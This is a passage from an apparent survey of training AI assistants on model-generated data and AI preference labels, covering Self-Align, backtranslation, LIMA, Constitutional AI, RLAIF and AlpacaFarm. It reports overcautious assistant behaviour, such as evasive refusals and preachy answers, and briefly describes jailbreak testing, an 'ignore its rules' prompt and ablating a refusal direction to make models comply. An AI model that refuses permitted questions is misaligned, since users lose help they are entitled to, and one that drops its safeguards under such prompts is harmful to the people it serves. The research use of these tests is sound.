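In the second stage, the model answers the requests using a prompt with 16 principles and five worked examples. One principle is that the assistant should discourage illegal or harmful activities. Each worked example includes "internal thoughts" in which the assistant identifies the relevant principles before replying. In one, a user asks who is president of the United States in 2025. The assistant notes that its knowledge ends in 2021, cites the rules about helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge,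 and explains that it can't predict the answer. Constitutional AI, by contrast, applies its principles to an answer the model has already written. After filtering out poor answers, Sun and colleagues had 258,878 pairs, covering about 71% of the requests.

The third stage fine-tunes the original base model on these requests and answers, leaving out the principles, examples and thoughts. This resembles context distillation, except that the model learns from complete sampled answers rather than from stored probabilities. Sun and colleagues report that the trained model did better than the prompted one on alignment tests. They attribute this to generalisation from direct training on good answers, but the filtering may also have helped.

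At this point the assistant's answers were too short, and it sometimes recited a Wikipedia passage without addressing the question. To fix this in the fourth stage, the researchers wrote a prompt that asked for detailed answers, used the trained model to generate 358,777 of them, and fine-tuned the base model again on those answers.

The table shows the effect on two tests. In the first, the model chooses the better of two answers in each of the roughly 200 comparisons that Askell and colleagues created. In the second, TruthfulQA, the model writes its own answers to questions that invite common misconceptions.

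| Test | LLaMA-65B | Dromedary before the repair | Final Dromedary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons: harmlessness | 71% | 91% | 91% |
| Comparisons: helpfulness | 83% | 86% | 85% |
| Comparisons: overall | 77% | 85% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA: truthful | 57% | 74% | 72% |
| TruthfulQA: truthful and informative | 53% | 57% | 61% |

The principles greatly improved harmlessness and hardly affected helpfulness. Dromedary came close to ChatGPT at recognising good answers, where ChatGPT scored 87% overall on the comparisons. The repair made the written answers more informative but slightly lowered several other scores, which Sun and colleagues call a "verbose tax".

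GPT-4 also compared several assistants' written answers to a set of general questions. It ranked Dromedary above text-davinci-003 but below ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT conversations. The researchers told GPT-4 to consider detail as well as accuracy, which favours longer answers, and Dromedary had two example conversations in its prompt. They left human evaluation to future work, so the evidence that people would like Dromedary's answers is indirect.

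Limited space may explain the short answers. The principles and examples took up about 1,800 tokens, which left the model only 256 tokens for its thoughts and answer together. Sun and colleagues later built a second version on Llama-2, which can read about 4,000 tokens, and gave it better-structured examples. The second version performed better even without the repair stage.

Sun and colleagues count fewer than 300 lines of human input: 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five examples. That count excludes 910 short training pairs from the Vicuna project, which they added to teach Dromedary what to say about itself. They also drew on Constitutional AI and Microsoft's Bing chatbot when writing the principles. The total is still tiny compared with InstructGPT's.

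### Writing requests for existing answers

In Self-Instruct and Self-Align, the model's mistakes go into its own training data. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by using answers that people had already written. Many passages on the web would be good answers to some question. A guide to pruning roses, for example, answers "How do I prune a rose?" Instruction backtranslation trains a model to write a question for each passage.

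The method begins with 3,200 pairs of requests and answers from Open Assistant, a collection of human-written conversations. Li and colleagues chose answers that human raters had ranked highest, so preference labels played a part in selecting the data. They fine-tuned LLaMA on these pairs to make a forward model, which writes an answer to a request, and a backward model, which writes a request to match an answer. The backward model then wrote requests for about 502,000 web passages.

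Many of these pairs were poor, because the passage was badly written or the request didn't fit it. The forward model rated each pair on a five-point scale, and the researchers fine-tuned a new model on the original examples and the best-rated pairs. This improved model rated all the pairs again, and the researchers included the 41,821 it rated highest in the training data for the final model, Humpback. During training, a sentence in the prompt indicated whether an example came from the web or from Open Assistant.

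The selection was essential. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, the win rate kept rising as researchers added more selected pairs, but unselected pairs did not improve the model's answers in any number. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024), which builds on the method, keeps both the backward model and the selection step.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the 65-billion-parameter Humpback won 83.7% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003. Guanaco, which other researchers had trained on about 9,000 human-written examples from the same collection, won 71.8%. Human judges' preferences roughly matched GPT-4's. A version of Humpback built on Llama-2-70B won 87.9%, less than the 92.7% for Meta's own chat model, which had about 1.4 million annotated examples.

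Backtranslation needs more human text than Dromedary, because people wrote the 3,200 examples and every web passage. But the model can learn from answers it could not have written itself, and the web passages need no further human work.

### How little data is enough?

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tested how few examples are needed to train an assistant. Their 1,000 examples all came from people, so the experiment is evidence about quantity but not directly about self-generated data. The researchers took 400 answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from Reddit and 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 answers themselves.

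The few examples were heavily selected. Zhou and colleagues took an answer from Stack Exchange only if it was the top answer to a highly rated question and users had given it a score of at least 10. They rejected answers that were too short, too long or in the first person. They also wrote their own answers in a uniform style, often acknowledging the question before answering it. The data therefore reflected human preferences, through both the users' votes and the researchers' own taste.

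Crowdworkers compared the resulting 65-billion-parameter model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 requests. They judged its answers equal to or better than text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases. They judged them equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43%, and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 Self-Instruct requests with answers from text-davinci-003. It was less reliable on safety, for which it had only 13 training examples. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive requests, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

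In smaller experiments, Zhou and colleagues found that more varied requests and better answers helped, but that adding more examples alone might not. Li and colleagues found that more data kept helping as long as its quality stayed high. These results are compatible, because a thousand good examples can be enough to produce a capable assistant even if tens of thousands can produce a better one.

### Implicit instruction tuning

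Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models on LIMA's answers with all the requests deleted. Normal fine-tuning on demonstrations minimises −log p(answer | request), whereas this version minimises −log p(answer | nothing). It therefore trains the model on what answers look like, but not on which answer belongs to which request.

It still learned to follow instructions. Llama-2-7B trained this way won 43.3% of its comparisons with the same model trained normally on LIMA, while the base model won 2.4%. Removing restatements of the question from the answers made almost no difference, so the result doesn't depend on them.

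The explanation seems to be that the base model can already match answers to requests. Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model gives a higher probability to the correct answer for a request than to an answer for a different request. The base Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time, and the normally tuned version 77.4%. But the base model lacks a tendency to answer requests at all.

Suppose the base model follows a request for a tiramisu recipe with another request with probability 0.90, a tiramisu recipe with probability 0.08 and an unrelated answer with probability 0.02. Training on answers alone might make both kinds of answer 100 times as likely relative to another request. The probabilities would then be about 0.08 for another request, 0.73 for the recipe and 0.18 for the unrelated answer. The recipe is still four times as likely as the unrelated answer, but the model now usually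 produces it.

Hewitt and colleagues also tried training on a single kind of task. The table gives win rates against the same base model trained normally on LIMA.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA answers without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Mathematics word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
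| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only to write poems from their titles still gave an ordinary prose answer when asked how American states got their names. A model trained on mathematics problems kept the format of its training data for similar problems, but on other prompts the only trace of that format was usually an odd ending of four hash signs and a number. The models trained on chess were the exception and replied to almost everything with a chess game.

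Training may not even be necessary for basic instruction-following. The researchers wrote three rules by hand and multiplied the resulting probabilities with the base model's:

p(next word) ∝ p_base(next word) · p_rules(next word)

The rules make the answer more likely to end as it gets longer, change the probabilities of 15 specific words, and penalise repetition. Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with these rules and 10.4% without the rule about ending.

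The opponent in these comparisons was a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about a thousand examples, and Hewitt and colleagues treat a win rate above roughly 10% as a sign of reasonable responses. The results show that basic instruction-following is easy to produce, but that is a much lower bar than being a good assistant. The base models may also have seen instruction data during pretraining, which Hewitt and colleagues say is increasingly common. To address this, they included OLMo-7B, whose developers had not intentionally added such data, and its results were similar.

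If fine-tuning mainly makes a model more likely to answer, that would help explain why Self-Instruct worked even though 42% of its outputs were wrong. A model can still learn to answer from wrong answers in the right format, and Wang and colleagues noticed that most of their faulty examples had the correct format or were partly correct.

### What imitation leaves out

All of these methods train a model to imitate. Each example makes one answer more probable without showing how it compares with the alternatives, so an excellent answer and a barely adequate one have the same effect. A preference label, by contrast, identifies a worse answer that the model should avoid.

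Askell and colleagues trained some models to imitate good outputs and others on pairs of better and worse outputs, then tested how well each could recognise the better one. The models trained on pairs did much better on tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as summarising a text, but only about as well as the others on tasks where an output is right or wrong, such as code that must pass tests. Most of what people want from an assistant is of the first kind. The experiment didn't test how well the models write, but the InstructGPT results suggest that comparisons help there too, since reinforcement learning with preference labels improved on demonstrations alone.

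Filtering recovers part of the missing information. Instruction backtranslation rates every pair but uses the ratings only to decide which to keep, so the model learns nothing from the roughly 460,000 pairs left out. Wang and colleagues suggested going further by training a reward model to choose among the generated answers, as OpenAI had done with human labels.

The assistants described so far came from base models released before 2025. Two papers from 2026 apply context distillation to other parts of training. *R³L* (2026) uses it in reinforcement learning. When the model fails at some step of a task, it tries again from that step with written guidance. If the second attempt succeeds, training makes the model more likely to produce it without the guidance. Unlike in plain imitation, the size of each change depends on the reward, so the model learns more from better attempts.

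*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains a model to grade answers in place of an expert. The model first assesses an answer with the expert's comments in its prompt, then learns to produce the same assessment without them. This recovered about 80% of the performance lost by using the model as the grader instead of the expert. Written comments alone worked as well as comments with scores, so an expert might be able to train such a grader without giving scores.

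## How does a model produce preference labels?

Preference labels record which of two answers is better, a comparison that imitation lacks. In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues had a language model produce these labels. The method is named after its constitution, a short list of written principles for criticising answers and choosing between them. In the first stage, a model rewrites its own harmful answers, and the rewritten versions serve as demonstrations. In the second, a model compares pairs of answers, and its choices replace human labels for harmlessness.

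### Critique and revision

The first stage begins with a model that Anthropic had trained by RLHF on labels for helpfulness alone, so it often complied with harmful requests. The researchers gave it requests designed to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a made-up app.

The researchers then ask the same model to criticise its answer and rewrite it. A program picks one of 16 principles at random, each made up of an instruction to criticise and an instruction to rewrite. Most principles concern harm in general, but others concern narrower questions, such as whether the answer suits young children or whether a sensitive friend would give it. In the wifi example, the model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy, and its revised answer advises against hacking.

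A revised answer has the same form as the original, so the model can revise it again under another principle. Bai and colleagues had the model do this four times for each request. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the model suggests taking small items at busy times. In its first revision, the model advises against theft and mentions food banks. In its second critique, it finds nothing wrong with that answer. In its fourth, it objects that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, so it removes it, although nothing suggests that the user is a child.

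Most of the improvement came from the first revision. Reward models trained on human labels scored each further revision higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness, though the researchers warn that high scores from these models are less reliable.

Writing a critique first improved the revisions of small models, but large models did almost as well when told to rewrite the answer directly. Although many critiques from the 52-billion-parameter model were inaccurate or overstated, its revisions were usually less harmful than the original answers. The researchers kept the critique step because it may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

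Finally, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, which came from 182,831 hostile requests, most of them written by a model. To preserve helpfulness, they added the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests, two for each. The resulting model was less harmful than the helpful model but more harmful than an assistant trained by RLHF to be both helpful and harmless, and it was less helpful than either.

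The main purpose of the first stage was to give the second a good starting point. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a model sometimes gives, so a model that already declines harmful requests politely needs less reinforcement learning.

### From two answers to a probability

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each hostile request. A separate labeller receives a prompt that contains the conversation, a principle and the two answers, marked A and B, and ends with the words "The answer is". In the basic version, this labeller is a pretrained model that has had no human feedback, and its prompt also includes a few worked examples. The researchers wrote 16 new principles for these comparisons. One is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

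The labeller doesn't have to write anything. The researchers read off the log-probabilities of A and B as its next token and rescale the two probabilities to add up to 1:

P(A) = e^(log-probability of A) / (e^(log-probability of A) + e^(log-probability of B))

If the log-probabilities are −1.2 for A and −2.0 for B, the probabilities are 0.301 and 0.135, and P(A) is 0.301 / 0.436, or about 0.69. This number is a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that A was preferred, equivalent to setting P(A) to 1.

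The reward model learns from a soft label p by minimising

L = −p · ln sigmoid(m) − (1 − p) · ln sigmoid(−m)

where m is its score for A minus its score for B. If m is 0.5, the reward model gives A a 62% chance of being the better answer, and the loss is 0.69 · 0.474 + 0.31 · 0.974, or about 0.63. When p is 1, the formula reduces to the usual loss for a human label.

### Why soft labels work better than hard ones

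The slope of this loss, sigmoid(m) − p, determines how strongly a label pushes the two scores apart. In the example it is 0.62 − 0.69, or −0.07, which widens the margin slightly. The push disappears when m reaches 0.8, because the reward model then also gives A a 69% chance. With a hard label, the slope is −0.38, more than five times as steep. It never reaches zero, however large the margin becomes, so the reward model learns to treat a slight preference like an obvious one.

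Bai and colleagues found that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. They suspect this is because the labeller was fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 69% chance of being better were better about 69% of the time. They checked the calibration on their own test questions. Soft labels from a badly calibrated labeller would carry its unjustified confidence or doubt into training.

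In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested GPT-4o and three smaller open models as judges on pairs of answers with known human preferences. Averaging all of a judge's possible verdicts, weighted by probability, was more accurate than using its single most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases.

Part of that advantage came from avoiding ties. When Llama-3.1-8B scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, its most likely scores for the two answers were equal in 35% of the pairs in one test. Constitutional AI's labeller chooses between two letters, so it has less to gain from avoiding ties. The experiment measured only the accuracy of the verdicts and did not train assistants on them.

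### Labels given after written reasoning

Bai and colleagues also tried asking the labeller to reason step by step before choosing. They used the helpful RLHF model for this because it generally wrote better reasoning than a pretrained one. But the reasoning usually ended by stating which answer was better, so the probabilities of the answer letters that followed were close to 0 or 1. These probabilities mostly reflect what the model has just written and contain little information about how close the two answers were.

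Sampling the reasoning several times could recover a soft label. If three of five attempts favoured A, the label for A would be 0.6. That requires several times as much computation, so the researchers clamped the probabilities instead, lowering any above 60% to 60% and raising any below 40% to 40%. Clamping to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and the narrower range helped more. Without clamping, the trained assistants gave more extreme answers.

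The loss formula suggests why. Training stops widening the margin when m = ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives these values:

| Label for A | Margin at which the push stops |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 0.80 | 1.4 |
| 0.60 | 0.4 |

Clamped labels therefore keep the differences in reward small. During reinforcement learning, extreme answers bring less extra reward, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model is larger by comparison. But clamping doesn't restore the lost information about how easy or hard each choice was, because nearly every pair ends up with a label of 0.6 or 0.4.

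Wang, Zhang and Choi found that reasoning narrows the spread of a judge's probabilities. In one test where GPT-4o ranked pairs, the standard deviation of its verdicts fell from 0.065 without reasoning to 0.002 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Judges that scored answers numerically were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons.

The results were different when the judge simply chose between two answers, as in Constitutional AI. Reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same test from 68.6% to 74.2%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 90.5% to 88.6%. A weak labeller may need to reason to find the better answer at all, and this benefit can outweigh the lost detail.

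Developers now more commonly have the labeller explain its reasoning before selecting an answer. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes reading the probabilities of A and B as a method used with earlier models.

### Averaging over principles

Each pair of answers gets only one principle, drawn at random, but the reward model has to fit the labels from all 16. Suppose that for one type of pair, 12 principles would give answer A a probability of 0.8. The other four, which warn against preachy answers, would give it 0.3. Across many such pairs, the loss is lowest when the reward model predicts the average:

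(12 · 0.8 + 4 · 0.3) / 16 = 0.675

The reward model thus learns an average of the judgments made under the different principles, although the labeller applies only one principle to each pair. Bai and colleagues report that this gave notably more robust behaviour than using one principle for every label. Their evidence is qualitative, but the claim is plausible because quirks in any one principle's wording have less influence. Averaging can't remove a bias that appears under every principle, such as a preference for longer answers or for the answer listed first.

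Using more principles in the first stage made the revisions more varied but did not raise their harmlessness scores. The researchers valued the variety because it provides a wider range of answers for reinforcement learning to draw on.

### How accurate the labels were

Before using a model as the labeller, Bai and colleagues tested whether it could recognise the better of two answers. Models already scored well over 90% on the comparisons that Anthropic had written in 2021, so the researchers added 217 harder ones, for a total of 438. Most of the new comparisons involved subtle harms, and in some the evasive answer was worse.

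"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" compared pretrained models, which answered questions in multiple-choice form, with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The pretrained models became more accurate as they grew. Reasoning helped the larger ones considerably, and averaging five attempts helped a little more. The researchers concluded from the trend that models with more than 52 billion parameters would be competitive with the reward models.

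Accuracy here means agreement with the Anthropic researchers who wrote the questions. Crowdworkers supplied the correct answers for two further tests, in which models had to judge whether the assistant had behaved harmfully in each of 254 conversations and sort 287 harmful conversations into nine types. Bai and colleagues took these results as a sign that more capable models would be better at identifying harm.

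### What the crowdworkers preferred

The researchers trained one reward model on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labeled by AI and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labeled by humans. They then ran reinforcement learning as in RLHF, using the earlier requests and about 965,000 more written by a model.

Crowdworkers judged the assistants in open-ended conversations, choosing between answers from two models at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 model versions. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, where a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 64%.

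The assistants trained with AI labels scored significantly higher on harmlessness than those trained with human labels and those from the first stage. They were also less harmful than the assistants trained with human labels at a given level of helpfulness. Having the labelling model reason before it chose a label seemed to make the assistant slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

The comparison on harmlessness somewhat favored the AI labels. Crowdworkers in the test had instructions to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless, but the human labels dated from an earlier period, when crowdworkers rewarded evasion. The AI labels matched the new instructions better. New human labels might have matched them too, but the experiment didn't test any.

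The researchers also scored conversations individually, rather than comparing pairs of answers. They trained a model to predict the harmfulness rating, from 0 to 4, that people would give a conversation, and applied it to answers to 64 hostile requests. During reinforcement learning, the assistant trained only for helpfulness became more harmful, while those trained for harmlessness became less harmful, whether their labels came from people or from a model. The researchers note that people may use such a scale differently, so the trends are more informative than the exact scores.

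The clearest change was in how the assistant declined. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, the version trained on human labels said it wouldn't respond, while the version trained on AI labels explained why theft is wrong and suggested assistance programmes. The human-label version also refused to say why so many prisoners in America are Black, while the other discussed bias in the justice system. Bai and colleagues describe the AI-label version as virtually never evasive.

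An assistant that avoided being evasive could become preachy instead. When asked whether Asians can be trusted, the assistant rejected the stereotype but also encouraged the user to consider therapy. Overtrained assistants could be too harsh and prone to stock reassurances. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or preachy answers, which seemed to help.

### Where the experiment still used human feedback

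The human labels for helpfulness influenced more than the reward model, because the helpful model trained on such labels also wrote the critiques and revisions and answered the ordinary requests in the first stage. It also produced the AI preference labels when the labeller wrote out its reasoning first.

The basic version of the second stage comes closest to avoiding human feedback, because a pretrained model chose between the answers. But those answers came from an assistant trained on the helpful model's output. The experiment therefore shows that a developer who already has a helpful assistant can make it harmless without human labels for harm. It does not show whether AI labels can also teach helpfulness, or whether the procedure works when it starts from a base model.

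*Constitutional AI from Base Models*, an undated blog post, describes a small attempt at the second of these. Llama-3.2-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters, was first fine-tuned on six human-written answers. It then criticised and revised its own answers under 18 principles. Finally, it trained on 42 pairs in which the revision counted as better than the original.

The preference training had almost no effect. Attempts to provoke harmful answers succeeded 88.75% of the time before it and 87.92% after it, averaged over ten runs. The author blames the small amount of data, which is plausible, since Anthropic had used more than 4,000 times as many comparisons. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a larger attempt would achieve.

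### Replications on small and open models

Anthropic's main results came from a model with 52 billion parameters. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated both stages with Llama 3-8B, which has 8 billion. The model first learned to follow instructions from a public dataset with answers by GPT-4, then revised its own harmful answers under Anthropic's principles. Direct preference optimisation replaced the separate reward model. GPT-4o chose the better answer in about 6,000 pairs, so only the critiques and revisions tested whether a small model can supervise itself.

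Harmful requests succeeded 71% of the time before the procedure and 42% of the time with the final model. The model's average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, fell from 6.05 to 5.46. The score dropped by one point on follow-up questions and by 0.22 on first answers. The final model also sometimes ended an answer by repeating the same polite farewell over and over.

Zhang traced the repetition to the first stage, in which many of the revisions contained strings of repeated emojis. Zhang tested only one model size, so the experiment cannot support the paper's conclusion that the ability to self-improve emerges only in larger models. The repeated emojis also suggest a fault that filtering could fix.

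Zhang tried such a filter in a follow-up report, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*. GPT-4o-mini removed emojis and repeated sentences from the revisions, and later from the pairs of answers, without changing whether an answer refused or complied. Training then ran smoothly, and the model came to favour the preferred answer in 68% of pairs. This is encouraging, but it does not establish that the repetition is gone, because Zhang had not yet tested the finished model's safety, helpfulness or tendency to repeat itself.

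Small models differ in how well they criticise their own answers. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested critique and revision, without further training, on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first removed one direction from the models' internal activity to suppress refusals, so that the models would start out complying. The two Llama-based models then greatly reduced the harm in their answers to 90 hostile requests. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 improved much less, mainly because they often failed to identify the harm. Some of their critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer.

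The difference may not come from the original models, because suppressing refusals also damaged Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 more. Qwen2.5's accuracy on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing, but it still did fairly well on multiple-choice questions about safety. A model can apparently miss harm in an open critique but recognise it when given options. If so, a small model might do better at Constitutional AI's second stage, where it only has to choose, than at its first.

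### Preference pairs without a judge

Some later projects create preference pairs without asking any model which answer is better. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) has a model critique and revise its own answer, then treats the revision as better than the original. One round of critique and revision provides both the demonstrations and the preference pairs. This avoids a separate labelling step but assumes that every revision is an improvement. Hugging Face's own examples include a critique that missed the harm.

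The project used the tuned version of Mistral-7B to write the answers and revisions, then trained the base version on them together with a large collection of ordinary conversations. The resulting model avoided harmful output on all ten test requests, compared with five for a baseline without the revisions. With an added prompt telling the model to ignore its rules, the figures fell to five and one. A version trained only on the revisions, without the preference pairs, did equally well, so this very small test shows no benefit from the pairs.

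Unlike Zhang, Hugging Face found no clear loss of helpfulness. Adding a small share of revisions to the ordinary conversations raised the MT-Bench score from about 6.25 to 6.38, probably because a capable tuned model had written the revisions. Part of the difference may be that Zhang fine-tuned only on revised answers to harmful questions, while Hugging Face also used ordinary answers, as Bai and colleagues had in their first stage.

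The pairs can also come from two models. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) uses written principles to give an assistant a personality, which Bai and colleagues had expected their method to make possible. The constitution is a list of about ten first-person statements, for instance that the assistant isn't afraid to tease gently. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers requests with this list in its prompt, and a small model answers the same requests without it. Training treats the larger model's answer as the better one. The small model then trains on these pairs and on 12,000 texts in which it describes itself or talks to itself in character.

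Maiya and colleagues trained 11 personalities into each of three open models, with little or no effect on general ability. They measured the change by telling a model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and asking a judge to identify its choice. Training raised the average correlation between the three models' rankings of about 150 traits from 0.44 to 0.87, so the models had moved towards the same character. But the judge was also GLM 4.5 Air, so the test may partly reflect how closely the models had come to match its interpretation of each trait.

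## Do AI labels train as good an assistant as human labels?

A fair test would have people and a model label the same pairs of answers, train one assistant on each set of labels, and ask people which assistant is better. Constitutional AI did not run this test, because its human labels reflected older instructions than its AI labels did. In 2023, researchers at Google and at Stanford ran tests much closer to this design and got different results.

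### Google's comparison on three tasks

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues had a language model relabel pairs of answers that people had already labelled. The pairs included about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries from OpenAI, and two sets from Anthropic on helpful and harmless dialogue, each with over 40,000 training examples. For each task, the researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each reward model for reinforcement learning. The version with AI labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

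All the models belonged to Google's PaLM 2 family. The researchers trained the smallest, PaLM 2 XS, and used the largest, PaLM 2 L, as the labeller. For summaries, they first fine-tuned the small model on summaries written by people. For dialogue, they started from a version of it that already followed instructions.

The labelling prompt contains instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the text with its two candidate answers, and a closing line such as "Preferred Response=". As in Constitutional AI, the probabilities of the two possible next tokens, here "1" and "2", give a soft label. The researchers asked about each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and averaged the results, because PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times in 18% of summary pairs. Some prompts also asked the model to reason first, as Bai and colleagues had tried.

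The best prompt differed by task. For summaries, it defined qualities such as coherence, accuracy and coverage, and asked for reasoning. Its labels matched the human ones on 78.0% of test pairs. For helpfulness, a short instruction that asked for reasoning worked best, with 69.1% agreement. For harmlessness, a short instruction with two worked examples worked best, with 72.1%. People agreed with each other on 73% to 77% of the summary pairs, but the researchers tested the labeller only on summary pairs where the person had been very confident, which were probably easier. Averaging 16 samples of reasoning lowered agreement on summaries to between 72.8% and 76.2%, although Bai and colleagues had seen a small benefit from averaging five.

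People then judged the trained models. For summaries and helpfulness, they ranked the models' answers to the same request. For harmlessness, they marked each answer as harmful or harmless.

| Result | As measured | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI labels beat starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human labels beat starting model | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 47% |
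| Helpfulness: AI labels beat starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: human labels beat starting model | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: AI labels beat human labels | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless answers: starting model | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless answers: human labels | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless answers: AI labels | 88% | 91% |

The correction matters because both kinds of training made summaries longer, from an average of 132 characters to just over 160. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts a rater's choice from the ratio of the two lengths, and used it to estimate the win rate at equal length. For summaries, the correction removed more than half of the advantage over the starting model, but the reduction was about the same for AI and human labels.

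For summaries and helpful dialogue, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of label, though a small difference is still possible. With 500 comparisons, for example, the 95% margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 4 points. The result suggests that a developer who would otherwise buy human labels like those in these datasets could use a large model instead with little loss in quality. The researchers also tried a fourth dataset, but neither kind of label brought a meaningful improvement there after the correction for length.

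The harmlessness result favours AI labels, as Constitutional AI's did, but it measures only whether answers are harmless, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. The result therefore supports using AI labels to reduce harmful answers, but doesn't show whether the resulting assistant was better overall.

A reward model's accuracy does not reliably predict the quality of the assistant trained with it. On all three tasks, reward models trained on human labels predicted new human labels better than those trained on AI labels (79.3% against 74.2% for summaries and 76.0% against 67.8% for helpfulness), but the final models were no better. Similarly, labels from the simplest summary prompt gave a more accurate reward model than labels from the detailed one (77.9% against 74.2%), yet people preferred the model trained with the detailed prompt in 59% of comparisons.

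Lee and colleagues also read some of the summaries. The model trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as the age of a post's author, while the one trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. When people scored 70 examples without knowing which model had written them, the difference between the models was not significant.

### A labeller no larger than the trained model

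PaLM 2 L is much larger than the model it helped train, so its labels may have passed on some of its greater ability. Lee and colleagues tested this on summaries by using a labeller the same size as the trained model, PaLM 2 XS. Its labels matched human ones only 62.7% of the time, and for 56% of pairs it chose the same position after the two summaries were swapped. Averaging the results from both orders tends to give these pairs labels near 0.5, indicating almost no preference.

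Even so, people preferred the resulting model to the starting model 68% of the time. This was not significantly different from the 71% achieved with the large labeller, and both figures fell to 59% after the correction for length. The labeller and the starting model were the same size, but the researchers had fine-tuned only the starting model specifically on summaries.

They then removed the reward model. In this variant, direct RLAIF, the labeller reads each new answer during reinforcement learning and rates it from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the labeller's probabilities:

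s = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + … + 10 · P(10)

If the labeller gives probabilities of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, then s is 7.1. The researchers rescale s to between −1 and 1 before using it.

A reward model learns from the starting model's answers, so it becomes less reliable as training changes how that model writes. Direct scoring avoids this problem because the labeller doesn't depend on those early answers, but the labeller has to run throughout training. With PaLM 2 XS as the labeller, the directly scored model beat the starting model in 74% of summary comparisons. It also beat the model trained with a reward model based on the same labeller's choices in 60% of comparisons, or 56% after the correction for length.

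For helpful dialogue, the labeller had the same weights as the starting model, and people preferred the trained version 66% of the time. AI labels can therefore improve a model even when the labeller is no stronger than the starting model.

### AlpacaFarm's simulated crowdworkers

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for an inexpensive substitute for crowdworkers so that researchers could compare training methods. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations and had it write pairs of answers to 10,000 other requests. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled the pairs, and so did a set of simulated annotators.

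The researchers made 13 simulated annotators by combining different OpenAI models with different prompts. These agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, about as often as a fourth person did (66%). Labels from the simulated annotators cost $6 to $12 per thousand, compared with $300 for people. For training, the researchers reversed 25% of the simulated labels at random to imitate human inconsistency.

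The simulation ranked training methods almost exactly as people did. The researchers ranked 11 systems by their win rates against OpenAI's text-davinci-003, once with simulated annotators supplying the training labels and judging the answers, and once with people doing both. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. The researchers had not trained some of the systems themselves, so only the judges differed for these. Without those systems, the correlation was 0.94. Researchers can therefore use simulated labels to choose a training method, but this does not mean that the labels train equally good models.

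Dubois and colleagues tested that separately, with crowdworkers as the judges:

| Labels used in reinforcement learning | Win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| None (demonstrations only) | 44% |
| Human labels | 55% |
| Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Simulated annotators with added noise | 43% |

The GPT-4 labels improved the model about half as much as the human labels did. With 805 test requests, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 5-point gap is roughly twice its standard error. Labels from the noisy annotators, which best predicted how methods would rank, did not improve the model.

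Two differences probably explain why AI labels did worse here than in Google's test. AlpacaFarm's requests covered many kinds of task, which may make it harder for a model to predict what people want. AlpacaFarm's human labels also had an advantage because the same group of crowdworkers supplied them and judged the results. Google's human labels came from earlier projects with other labellers.

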